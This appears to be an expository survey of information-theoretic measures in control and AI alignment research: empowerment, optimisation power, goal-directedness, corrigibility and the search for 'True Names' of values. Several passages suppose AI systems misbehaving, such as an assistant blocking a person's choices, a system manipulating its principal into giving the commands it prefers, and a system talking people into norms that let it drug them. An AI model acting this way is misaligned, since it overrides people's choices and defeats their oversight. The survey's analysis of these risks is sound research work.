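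Now suppose the sensor is wrong 11 per cent of the time. The controller still flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1, so the bit ends as 1 exactly when the sensor was wrong. The final state has the entropy of the 11 per cent coin.

| Controller | Information gathered (bits) | Entropy at the end (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor wrong 11% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
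| Perfect sensor | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In each row, the controller removes as much entropy as it gathers information. Touchette and Lloyd proved that no controller can do better than this, apart from what its actions can achieve blindly:

entropy removed ≤ largest blind reduction + I(X;C)

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gave a proof in four steps:

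1. Once the sensor has given a reading, the controller is in the same position as a blind controller facing a system with less uncertainty. Its action can lower this remaining entropy by at most the largest blind reduction.
2. This holds for every reading, so it also holds on average: H(X′|C) is at least H(X|C) minus the largest blind reduction.
3. Someone who doesn't know what the controller chose is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C).
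4. The entropy removed is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) plus the largest blind reduction, and H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

Touchette and Lloyd summarised their result as saying that each bit gathered gives at most one bit of extra control. This is right only if the largest blind reduction is calculated from the starting conditions that best suit the blind controller, as the 2004 version makes explicit.

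For example, a ball is equally likely to be in any of four cups. Lever A moves the ball from cup 2 to cup 1 and leaves it in place if it is in any other cup. Lever B moves the ball from cup 3 or 4 to cup 1, from cup 1 to cup 3, and from cup 2 to cup 4. Pulling either lever blindly lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A sensor that shows whether the ball is in the first two cups or the last two supplies one bit, and the right lever then always puts the ball in cup 1. That one bit has lowered the final entropy from 1.5 bits to zero. The theorem still holds, because lever A can lower the entropy by a whole bit when the ball is equally likely to be in cup 1 or 2.

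### When information goes to waste

A controller may also gain less control than the information it gathers would allow. Suppose the bit starts as 1 only 11 per cent of the time, and the sensor is again wrong 11 per cent of the time. A reading of 0 makes it almost certain that the bit is 0. After a reading of 1, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it doesn't matter whether the controller flips it. The sensor supplies 0.21 bits of information on average, but the controller can't use them to do better than leaving the bit alone.

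A better control rule sometimes recovers the loss. Touchette and Lloyd studied a controller that measures how far an object is from its target and moves it back by the measured distance. If the distance and the sensor's error follow bell curves with the same spread, the sensor supplies half a bit of information about the distance, by the same formula that gives the capacity of a telephone line. But moving the object by the full reading replaces the original distance with the sensor's error, which is just as large on average, so it removes no uncertainty. Moving the object by half the reading removes half a bit of uncertainty, as much as the sensor supplied.

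The theorem is most useful for systems that become less predictable by themselves. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, a formula that repeatedly calculates a new number from the last:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

For some values of r, the results are chaotic, and a tiny error in x grows at every step. A controller can hold x near a target by slightly changing r. If every available change still doubles the uncertainty about x at each step, a controller without a sensor loses one bit of information about x per step. A sensor must supply at least that much to keep the uncertainty from growing. In their simulation, control began at step 50 and kept x close to the target. When they switched it off at step 150, x began to swing wildly again.

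Mutual information is useful here because the theorem gives the minimum sensor accuracy an engineer needs to stabilise an unstable machine, whatever the design. In the 1940s, Hendrik Bode showed that feedback which suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must generally amplify them at others. Later work connected this limit to information theory. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes information-theoretic versions of Bode's result that apply to any stabilising controller that doesn't depend on future signals, including controllers that learn.

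The theorem doesn't cover everything people want from control. Touchette and Lloyd said that control requires the ability to limit entropy, but also requires more. A thermostat that holds a bath at exactly 90 °C has removed all uncertainty about the temperature, but it has failed if the target was 37 °C.

### Empowerment

Touchette and Lloyd also measured how far a controller can choose a system's final state, using the mutual information between the controller's choice and that state, for a given starting state. A year after their second paper, three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire turned a similar quantity into a goal.

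Designers of robots and simulated animals usually have to write a new *utility function* for each task, to score situations by how desirable they are. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a single function that would suit any organism or machine. They drew on the board game Othello, where players do better if they keep more moves available. Money and social status also give people more options. Others have since proposed their function as a goal for AI systems.

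They defined *empowerment* as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it senses later. The agent performs a sequence of n actions, Aₜ to Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁, and its sensor then has the reading Sₜ₊ₙ. The n-step empowerment is

E = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences. If a hundred different actions all lead to the same reading, empowerment is zero. An introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013), emphasises that the quantity measures potential influence, so an agent can have high empowerment while it does nothing.

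Klyubin and colleagues' first example is an agent on a square grid that can move one cell in four directions or stay where it is, and can sense its exact position. Nothing is random, so each sequence of actions leads to one known cell. Capacity is then the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach, and the agent achieves it by choosing action sequences so that every reachable cell is equally likely. Away from walls, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent in place.

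| Place | Steps | Reachable cells | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 1 | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 |
| Corner | 1 | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |
| Open grid | 2 | 13 | log₂ 13 = 3.70 |
| Corner | 2 | 6 | log₂ 6 = 2.58 |
| Open grid | 5 | 61 | log₂ 61 = 5.93 |

An agent taking two steps in the open can choose among 25 sequences of actions but reach only 13 cells, because going left and then up leads to the same cell as going up and then left.

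### The early experiments

Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid and calculated five-step empowerment. A box that can't move blocks some paths, so empowerment near it falls from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86. If the agent can push the box and sense its position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. The formula was the same in all three cases and had no term for the box.

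In a maze of 100 cells, ten-step empowerment was generally higher in cells that were closer on average to the rest of the maze. This is reassuring but not very surprising, since an agent that starts close to many cells can reach many of them in ten steps.

In a second paper, *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used a program to evolve an agent's sensor. A source at the centre of a grid gave off a signal that weakened with distance, and the sensor reported which of up to 20 nearby points had the strongest signal. Over 1,000 generations, the program mutated the arrangement of these points and kept the sensors that gave the highest four-step empowerment. For an agent that started at the source, the best sensor gave 4.32 bits, the most that 20 different readings can carry, and roughly recorded the agent's position. For agents that started far from the source, the best sensors gave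 between 2.8 and 3.2 bits and recorded the direction of the source instead.

The program used empowerment to select sensors, so the experiment shows that empowerment can shape a sensor to fit its surroundings. It doesn't test Klyubin and colleagues' central hypothesis, that a function of this kind helps individuals survive.

### Does a theorem stand behind empowerment?

Since empowerment is a channel capacity, Shannon's theorem applies to it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that the operational meaning of empowerment, like that of any capacity, concerns codes that use the channel many times. Suppose an agent can try to go left or right but goes the wrong way 11 per cent of the time. Its one-step empowerment is half a bit. If it could make 1,000 such moves from the same spot, it could send almost 500 bits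 to its own sensor with hardly any errors. But a move usually takes the agent to a different spot, and few people were interested in how many bits an agent can send to itself. An agent that moves only once goes the way it intended 89 per cent of the time, and the half bit does not limit what it is trying to do.

Without noise, empowerment has a plain meaning for a single use, because it counts the outcomes that the agent can bring about at will. But it doesn't distinguish the outcomes worth having from the rest. Klyubin and colleagues gave the example of an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they are useful for anything else. Klyubin and colleagues presented the link between empowerment and survival as a hypothesis. To pass the test, they would have needed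 a theorem showing, for example, that an animal with less than a certain empowerment can't avoid a certain number of dangers.

Experiments on people offer some of the support Shannon asked for in 1956. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. These results could justify using empowerment to predict when a task will frustrate people, but they don't show that it limits how well anyone can perform.

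## Measuring optimisation and agency in AI alignment, 2008 to 2026

Developers train an AI system by adjusting it until it scores well on some task, but a good score doesn't show whether the system pursues a goal. A chess program that plans ahead and a table of memorised moves might win the same test games, yet only the program that plans would keep winning from unfamiliar positions. Alignment researchers would like to tell such systems apart, because a system that pursues a goal may reach it in ways its designers didn't expect. They would also like to define precisely the kind of help that leaves people in charge, so that developers could train systems to give it. Several researchers have tried to use Shannon's measures both to identify systems that pursue goals and to define this kind of help.

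### How small a target the system hit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment, proposed a measure called optimisation power in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of all possible outcomes and a baseline, which is the probability of each outcome if nothing were steering. For an outcome x,

optimisation power = log₂ (1 / P(an outcome at least as good as x))

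If 1,024 outcomes are equally likely at baseline, reaching the best one counts as 10 bits of optimisation. Reaching the second best counts as 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good.

Yudkowsky also used code lengths to decide when to call something an optimiser. Describing what a system wants and how capable it is takes some number of digits. The description is worth having if it shortens the record of what happens next by more digits than it contains, and if no simpler explanation does as well. A coin that always lands heads fails the second condition, because "it always lands heads" is simpler than "it wants to land heads". A strong chess program qualifies, at least for a weaker player, who can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

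The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. If a room would be tidy only one time in 2,048 without a robot, a robot that tidies it has 11 bits of optimisation power. If the owner would have tidied the room half the time anyway, the same robot has one bit. The owner can measure this baseline by leaving the robot off for a while, but nobody can rerun history without a particular AI system.

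The measure also ignores how hard the outcome was to reach. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first counts for far more bits. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked how intelligence differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with the bits achieved in one area. He defined it as efficient optimisation across many areas, but the formula has no term for efficiency.

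Another reader pointed out that a high score can be evidence against an optimiser. If any optimiser that might be at work would score at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits suggests that none is present, although chance alone would do this well only once in 1,024 tries.

### Utility as a description length

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely at baseline, an action that always produces the middle one has 0.58 bits of optimisation power. An action that produces the worst or the best outcome with equal probability averages 0.79 bits, although its average utility is 2 rather than 3.

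In February 2021 John Wentworth connected the utilities themselves with code lengths. If the world has finitely many possible states, any utility function u defines a set of probabilities,

P(x) = 2^(u(x)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1. A code designed for these probabilities uses log₂ Z − u(x) digits for state x, so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one digit. The table applies this to a building site.

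| State of the site | Utility | Probability in the model | Digits in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished house | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Half-built house | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Pile of timber | 0 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Pile of bricks | 0 | 1/8 | 3 |

These are the probabilities of Shannon's four-letter source, so his code for A, B, C and D also works here. A builder who turns the timber into a house raises the utility by 2 and shortens the description from three digits to one. The probabilities represent what the builder wants rather than a prediction of what will happen on the site.

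The average description length is a cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of the site's actual state plus the excess caused by a mismatch with the model. Wentworth concluded that when an agent can't change the entropy, maximising utility means making the world resemble a model as closely as possible. If the agent can change the entropy, matching the model may not be the best strategy. A builder who leaves sites in exactly the model's proportions averages 1.75 digits, while one who finishes every house averages 1.

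The equivalence is exact, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that it doesn't measure how much optimisation has taken place. The standard theory of utility fixes only the ratios between differences in utility, so doubling every number in the table describes the same builder. Yet the same building work then shortens the description by four digits instead of two. In Shannon's theory, the frequencies of a source set the scale, because a code designed for the wrong frequencies wastes digits. Nothing comparable sets the scale for a builder, whose wishes have no frequencies to count, and nobody has to transmit the state of the site.

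### Conditions that lead back to expected utility

A more general attempt, in August 2023, began by listing conditions that a measure of optimisation should meet, much as Shannon had done for uncertainty:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the measure only slightly.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves it unchanged.
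3. It is zero when an action leaves average utility at its baseline, and it rises whenever average utility rises.
4. If chance decides between two actions, the measure is the average for the two, weighted by their probabilities.

The only formulas that meet all of these are versions of expected utility, with the baseline as the zero point and some choice of unit. One example is

(average utility after the action − average utility at baseline) / (utility of the best outcome − utility of the worst)

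With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, this gives 0.17 for the certain middle outcome and −0.08 for the gamble. The order is now right, but it was already clear from the average utilities. Shannon's conditions led to a quantity that turned out to be the limit on compression, whereas these lead back to one that economists had used for decades.

The proof doesn't rule out a useful measure, because someone might find a revealing choice of unit or reject one of the conditions. Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, suggested dropping the fourth condition. His measure finds the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would give a result at least as good as the action's. The size of the change is the average number of bits wasted by describing baseline outcomes with a code designed for the changed probabilities. If a robot raises the chance of a tidy room from 50 to 90 per cent, it scores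 0.74 bits. If it raises the chance to 99 per cent, it scores 2.33 bits, and the score grows without limit as the chance approaches 100 per cent. The measure meets the remaining conditions, but it still depends on the baseline, and no theorem connects it to a question people had already asked.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth has also used information theory to study which concepts a mind is likely to form. People describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, for example, not by the position of every molecule. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth suggests that most human concepts summarise the information that is still relevant at a distance. If AI systems had to use many of the same concepts, researchers could more easily recognise those concepts inside the systems.

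Wentworth compares the world to the party game in which each player whispers a message to the next. By the data processing inequality, the information each message carries about the first can never rise from one player to the next. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit, and later steps lose almost nothing. He proves that a step loses no information only if some feature of the message always passes through unchanged and carries all the remaining information about the first message.

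For example, when a binary digit passes through a series of lines, each with an 11 per cent error rate, only 0.06 bits of information about it remain after the fifth line and 0.005 after the tenth. If the lines never add or drop a digit, the receiver still knows the message's exact length but almost nothing about its content. Similarly, in a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules, while their number, their total energy and the volume of the box stay fixed. Physicists describe a gas with these quantities, or with others calculated from them.

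The surviving feature can also be spread over many copies, with no single copy preserving it. Suppose someone cuts two copies of a piece of string, throws the original away, and then does the same with each copy. Each cut is typically off by 1 millimetre. After nine rounds there are 512 strings, each typically about 3 millimetres off the original length. Their average is typically only 1 millimetre off, and it hardly changes in later rounds because the new errors mostly cancel out.

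One commenter called the mathematics close to tautological. The feature that survives in the proof is the set of probabilities that the latest message gives for the first one. That set always exists, but the theorem doesn't equate it with temperature or anything else a person would recognise. The commenter also noted that the proof covers only information that a step conserves perfectly, whereas real information may only approach its limit gradually.

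Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023. He shared Wentworth's hope of finding concepts that any capable mind would use, and had questioned him at length about the mathematics. He thought the intuitions were good but the technical results didn't support the claims Wentworth based on them. One related theorem describes which information survives when parts of a system are repeatedly redrawn at random, one at a time, to fit the rest. It works only for infinitely many variables, and Soares found a case where its result differs from the limit of larger and larger finite systems. There are only finitely many windows, so the theorem can't explain the concept of a window.

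Soares's other main objection concerned a theorem about the form probabilities must take if a short summary captures everything relevant in a large body of data. Soares argued that the theorem assumes such summaries exist, when the hard part is explaining why they exist so often. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. These objections don't affect the proof of the Telephone Theorem, but they weaken the case that it explains human concepts. Soares still hoped that someone would repair the results for finite systems.

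### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Yudkowsky had suggested that we should speak of a goal only where doing so improves our predictions, an idea he shared with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's version into a formula. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and runs one way or the other. To measure how far the mouse pursues the cheese, they proceed as follows:

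1. They choose a decision (which way the mouse runs) and a goal (getting the cheese).
2. For each possible rate of success, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its success.
3. They choose whichever of these models best predicts the real mouse, and compare it with a model that gives every option the same probability.

The score is

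goal-directedness = max E[Σ (log₂ m(d) − log₂ (1/n))]

where m(d) is the probability that the model gave to the decision the mouse made, n is the number of options, E is the average over the mouse's behaviour, and the sum runs over all its decisions.

| Mouse's behaviour | Goal-directedness (bits) |
|---|---|
| Runs either way at random | 0 |
| Runs to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| Runs to the cheese 89% of the time | 0.50 |
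| Always runs to the cheese | 1 |
| Always runs away from the cheese | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 for the second mouse and 0.69 for the fourth. By the source coding theorem, someone who knows where the cheese was each time can record 1,000 runs of the second mouse in about 722 binary digits instead of 1,000. The saving per run is the mouse's goal-directedness in bits.

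Doubling the utilities changes Wentworth's description length but not this score, because the method tries every rate of success. The score is also zero for any goal that the system can't affect, such as changing the weather in the case of a mouse. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score, because its behaviour isn't accidental either. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign would distinguish it from a mouse that always seeks the cheese.

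A high score is harder to interpret, because a system can score higher just by having more decisions to make. A mouse that makes ten perfect choices between two directions scores 10 bits. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and describe the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, but it compares the goal only with random behaviour. The coin that always lands heads therefore gets the maximum score for the goal of landing heads, whereas Yudkowsky would have rejected that goal because a simpler explanation works as well.

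Often nobody knows what the goal might be. A company might suspect that its recommendation system is trying to change what users like, without knowing in which direction. The method then tries a set of possible goals and keeps the one that predicts the system's behaviour best, so the result depends on which goals are in the set. A perfectly predictable system gets the maximum score if the set includes a goal that rewards exactly what it does. The analyst also has to decide which parts of the system count as decisions. The published tests of the method are small, and the score describes behaviour in situations the analyst has modelled, while safety researchers mostly worry about situations the analyst has not modelled.

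*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies a different measure to language models that carry out tasks by reading and writing text. Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the most information that an agent's actions could carry about its later situation. The 2025 version is instead the mutual information between the actions the agent actually chooses and later states, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent encounters. The argument for treating it as a sign of ability is that an agent with more influence over the future will earn more reward on average if all outcomes are equally likely to be rewarded.

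In the mouse example, this kind of empowerment is very different from goal-directedness. A mouse that runs either way at random has one bit of it, because its choice decides where it ends up. A mouse that always runs to the cheese has none, because its choice adds no information once we know where the cheese is. The mouse that succeeds 89 per cent of the time scores half a bit on both measures. The two measures always add up to one bit in this example, so a safety test that relied on the new one alone would give its lowest score to the mouse that pursues its goal most reliably.

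### Empowerment as an objective

Other researchers want to use empowerment as the goal of an AI system. Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argued that a safe system should aim to increase people's empowerment and doesn't need a detailed model of human values. He reasoned that money, knowledge and health help with almost any aim, so a system can help people without knowing their aims. He admitted that people also have other values, such as love and sexual attraction, but thought these were the most likely to change over time and that building a fixed version of them into a powerful system could be disastrous.

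Cannell discussed several difficulties with the definition. If empowerment counts only what an agent senses, the agent gets a lot of it from a mirror, or from a computer command that repeats whatever the user types. Measuring the agent's effect on the world avoids this. A harder problem is that channel capacity treats every sequence of actions as equally available. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so by this measure you practically own the money, even though you could never work out what to type.

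Cannell replied that any powerful system will need a realistic model of what it can do, whether it serves itself or others, so developers will have to solve these problems anyway. This argument is more convincing for the system's own abilities than for other people's. If a system overestimates its own power, its plans will fail, but it may never detect that it has overestimated a person's power.

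Early experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, which Cannell describes, tested artificial assistants that try to maximise the number of states another agent, the leader, can reach. The assistants had no information about the leader's goal. In a grid world, an assistant learned to open a door for the leader. In a game of tag, assistants that protected the leader's choices did better than assistants trained directly on the task.

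In one grid-world failure, an assistant that planned only a few steps ahead blocked the leader from entering a tunnel with a high reward at the end. By Klyubin's formula, an agent on an open grid has 5.93 bits of five-step empowerment, but in a tunnel one cell wide it can reach at most 11 cells, or 3.46 bits. By the assistant's measure, blocking the tunnel therefore protected the leader from a bad decision. Assistants that planned further ahead let the leader through.

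Planning further ahead doesn't solve the underlying problem that the measure counts all the futures a person can reach, regardless of which ones they want. Someone who spends their savings on a house has fewer options the next day, so an assistant that maximised options might try to stop the purchase. The assistant would also have to be told whose options count when giving one person more leaves another with fewer.

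*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposed a narrower goal. A *corrigible* system lets people correct it or shut it down. Under the proposal, the system's only goal would be to empower a designated person or group, the *principal*, to understand, correct and control it. It would keep itself running only as long as the principal wanted to use it.

In their examples, a system that finds the refrigerator door open should close it and tell the principal, because the principal can easily open the door again but can't unspoil the food. If the principal orders it to throw away everything in the pantry, it should not give the usable cans to a food bank, since that would serve some other goal. For the same reason, a system that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust doesn't count as corrigible.

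Much therefore depends on who the principal is. Potham and Harms call for certifying principals and for technical limits that would block some harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Such limits are hard to reconcile with a system whose only goal is to defer, unless developers enforce them from outside.

Potham and Harms propose experiments but report no results. They want to train models with between 7 billion and more than 70 billion parameters and test whether the models accept shutdown, changed goals and new instructions that conflict with old ones. One method would reward a model according to a formal measure of corrigibility, which they still have to design. Channel capacity alone would not be an adequate measure, because the capacity from the principal's commands to the system's behaviour is just as large when the system has persuaded the principal to give the commands the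 system prefers.

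## Can agency and values be defined as cleanly? The argument from Shannon's case, 2018 to 2026

Optimisation power, goal-directedness and empowerment all depend on choices the analyst has to make, such as a baseline or a list of possible goals. Some alignment researchers think better definitions exist and developers need them before building very powerful systems. John Wentworth uses Shannon's theory as a precedent for this view, but an earlier argument for it relied on other parts of the history of science.

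### Deconfusion

Nate Soares (2018), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the term *deconfusion* for research that lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His first example is the question of what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of 8 + ∞ = ∞. Soares couldn't answer this sensibly at ten, and he says the best mathematicians of 1700 couldn't either. He could by twenty, because Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts that he only had to learn.

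Soares also cites Michael Faraday, who recorded his understanding of electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations, and Archimedes, who solved calculus problems some two thousand years before calculus became a method others could learn. A footnote adds the reformulation of Newton's mechanics, Augustin-Louis Cauchy's work on real analysis, complex numbers and the foundations of mathematics. Shannon is not among his examples of deconfusion. Soares compares his institute's research to Faraday's notes "at best", and says most of his colleagues don't expect a solution to alignment to compress nearly as well as calculus or Maxwell's equations.

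Soares worried that developers could build a capable system without understanding it. Evolution produced humans without any understanding of them, selecting them for having children, and they went on to invent birth control. To avoid a similar surprise, developers would need to know what it means to aim an optimiser at a task. Soares admitted that he still had to take care to avoid nonsense when explaining "optimization" or "aiming".

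Researchers disagree about how much such work has to deliver. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) separate deconfusion, which could help even if it never produced a precise theory, from two stronger hopes: a theory precise enough to build at least one safe system, and a theory that roughly predicts what any AI system will do, including systems whose inner workings nobody understands. They compare the two hopes to "there exists" and "for all" in logic.

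Shannon's noisy-channel theorem includes a claim of each type, but he proved that good codes exist without identifying one, and engineers needed decades to find codes they could use. An equally abstract proof that some safe AI system exists would not give developers a way to build one.

### From an eavesdropper to human values

Wentworth's argument in *Why Agent Foundations?* begins with a simple plan for alignment, in which people label actions as good or bad and developers train a system to do what gets good labels. This can go wrong because people sometimes label bad things as good, or because the system may learn a goal that fits the labels in training but not elsewhere. Neither problem has to be serious until a powerful system optimizes strongly for its goal.

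Wentworth then cites *Goodhart's law*, which says that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people or machines optimise for it. He repeats a story about a Soviet factory that was rewarded for the number of nails it made and produced tiny, useless ones. When the planners switched to rewarding total weight, it made nails like lumps of steel.

Wentworth gives a counterexample to the common conclusion that every formal target will fail like this. In his example, a piece of secure electronics might leak its secrets by radio. The designers make sure that the stray signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an eavesdropper still recovers the secrets using fourth-order statistics, which involve products of four readings or the fourth power of a single reading.

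Suppose, for instance, that the circuit holds a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the stray signal depends on it as follows:

| Secret bit | Stray signal in volts (probability) | Average | Average square | Average fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 (1/2), 1 (1/2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 (1/8), 0 (3/4), 2 (1/8) | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The signal has zero correlation with the bit and the same average power for both values of the bit, so a designer who checked only these would not detect any dependence. But the average fourth power of the voltage differs, so an eavesdropper on a noisy line could find the bit by averaging the fourth powers of many readings. Without noise, no voltage occurs with both values of the bit, so a single reading reveals it and the mutual information is one bit.

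If the designers instead bring the mutual information to zero, the circuit meets Shannon's condition for perfect secrecy, because each voltage is just as likely whatever the secret is. The data processing inequality then guarantees that no calculation on the signal, including ones not yet invented, can reveal anything about the secret.

Wentworth calls a definition that holds up under this kind of pressure a *True Name*. He argues that such definitions are possible because mutual information is one, and that alignment researchers should look for the True Names of goals and values. With a True Name for goals, they could inspect a trained system to see whether it was pursuing something its developers didn't intend. A True Name for human values could replace the labels, as could a True Name for corrigibility or a "pointer", a procedure that works out people's values automatically. To test a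 candidate definition, researchers would have to show, by proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

The example refutes the claim that every definition fails under pressure, but it doesn't show that values, or even many concepts, have a robust definition. It also uses mutual information where it works best, as a quantity to reduce to zero. Mutual information is much less reliable as a quantity to maximise, and a system told to promote human values would be maximising. Empowerment, for example, maximises mutual information, and an animal in total darkness scores higher on it if it can flash a light at its own eyes.

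### Zero, nearly zero, and everywhere

A commenter objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Two fair coins flipped three times each may both come up heads, heads, tails. The mutual information calculated from those flips alone is 0.92 bits, although the coins are unrelated. The true value is probably never exactly zero either, since gravity alone makes any two objects affect each other slightly.

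Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is always within some small number ε of the true utility, choosing the option with the highest proxy value loses at most 2ε of true utility. For example, suppose a program scores plans out of 100 and is never off by more than 3 points. If the best plan is truly worth 90, the program gives it at least 87. The plan with the highest score must also score at least 87, so it is truly worth at least 84. The loss is at most 6 points, however many plans the program searches.

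The proof is correct, but it depends heavily on the word "always". Suppose the program badly overrates one plan in 10,000. Someone who checks 1,000 plans at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. A search through a million plans will include about 100 overrated ones, which are the most likely to be ranked highest. To rule them out, developers need a reason to trust the program on plans that nobody has checked, which is what a True Name was supposed to provide. Wentworth's bound therefore defines which errors are tolerable, but it doesn't help anyone find a proxy that makes only those errors.

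Small leaks can also add up. If each reading carries a thousandth of a bit of information about a secret bit, an eavesdropper might guess it correctly 51.9 per cent of the time from one reading. If the circuit leaks the same bit 10,000 times with independent noise, a majority vote is correct about 99.99 per cent of the time. The designers have to limit the total leak over the circuit's life, not just the leak per reading.

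Other commenters pointed out that designers don't have to rely on samples. Programmers routinely write programs that stop, even though nobody can write a program that decides whether any given program will stop. Similarly, engineers who know how a circuit works can put enough lead around it to keep the leak within a chosen tolerance.

This works only for the leaks they know about. A calculation of mutual information covers only the variables the designer included, here the secret and the radio signal. If an eavesdropper listens to the circuit's vibrations instead, the proof is still true but no longer protects the secret. One commenter defended True Names by distinguishing unforeseen uses of a known leak from leaks that are themselves unknown. The definition rules out every unforeseen use of a known leak, and it helps designers look systematically for unknown leaks by asking what each component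 could reveal. A broken guarantee also shows that some assumption was false, which helps an engineer who can repair the circuit afterwards. It helps less if the failure is a powerful AI system acting on a mistaken definition of what people want.

Alignment researchers who look for True Names, though, mainly hope to build a system that would help them find the gaps, rather than to contain a hostile one. Such a system might make small errors survivable, but it would already need goals close to the intended ones.

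### Are values too messy?

Another commenter argued that human values are messy, and so is any rule for deciding which of a person's impulses are real values and which are biases. Wentworth answered that things often look messy until someone finds the right concept. He gave the example that what makes a nail valuable is complicated, but competitive markets and reputations lead factories to make good nails, and economists have a clean mathematical theory of markets. He had once told his adviser that biology was too messy for some of their research goals, and later decided he had been wrong.

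The commenter replied that markets reward good nails only within limits, and stop doing so if a factory owner is clever enough or customers are irrational enough. Wentworth accepted these limits but considered it a strength of the theory that they are stated explicitly.

The example of English supports part of Wentworth's answer. The formula for entropy fits on one line, but English is full of irregularities, and researchers need models with billions of parameters to estimate its entropy. So a short definition can apply to something very complicated, and a short pointer to human values might exist even if a full description of those values would fill a library.

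A model of English can be tested against the next letter, but it is less clear what would refute a claim about a person's values. The person's present preferences may contradict each other or rest on false beliefs. If the test is whether the person is satisfied afterwards, a system could pass by changing what satisfies them. Someone has to decide which changes of mind count, and people disagree about that for moral reasons as well as because they lack a formula.

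### Advice and manipulation

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses this difficulty. Steven Byrnes studies how to make AI systems with motives loosely modelled on human ones. He worries that a system that wants people to feel good, and also wants to respect their norms, might gradually talk them into norms that allow it to drug everyone. He therefore looked for a definition that separates manipulation from good advice.

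Byrnes argues that the everyday concept of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and stop there, as though his will had no causes. But everything Ahmed wants also has causes, including his biology and his past conversations. The better an AI system understands those causes, the less sense it can make of a line between Ahmed's own will and outside influence. Byrnes compares this with the impression that the moon follows you as you walk. A NASA engineer may have the same impression but doesn't use it to plot a course there, and an advanced AI system might likewise keep the human idea of manipulation without using it to make plans.

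Byrnes then goes through the replacements he could think of. These are the main ones:

| Proposed rule for the AI system | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| Leave people's values as they would be if it did nothing | It also couldn't help people to rethink their values |
| Move people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection | Reflection may have no definite result, and he knows no way to give such a system this motive |
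| Keep people as agents, whose ends an observer can predict better than their means | A brainwashed person can pursue a new goal just as cleverly |
| Don't care what people end up wanting | It would explain hard things badly, because good teachers care what their listeners end up believing, and beliefs affect desires |
| Keep its effects on the world small | A true and useful fact can have enormous effects |
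| Follow human judgements of what is good | The system could gradually shift those judgements |

His "current guess" is that manipulation, empowerment, agency and corrigibility have no True Names, or none useful for alignment.

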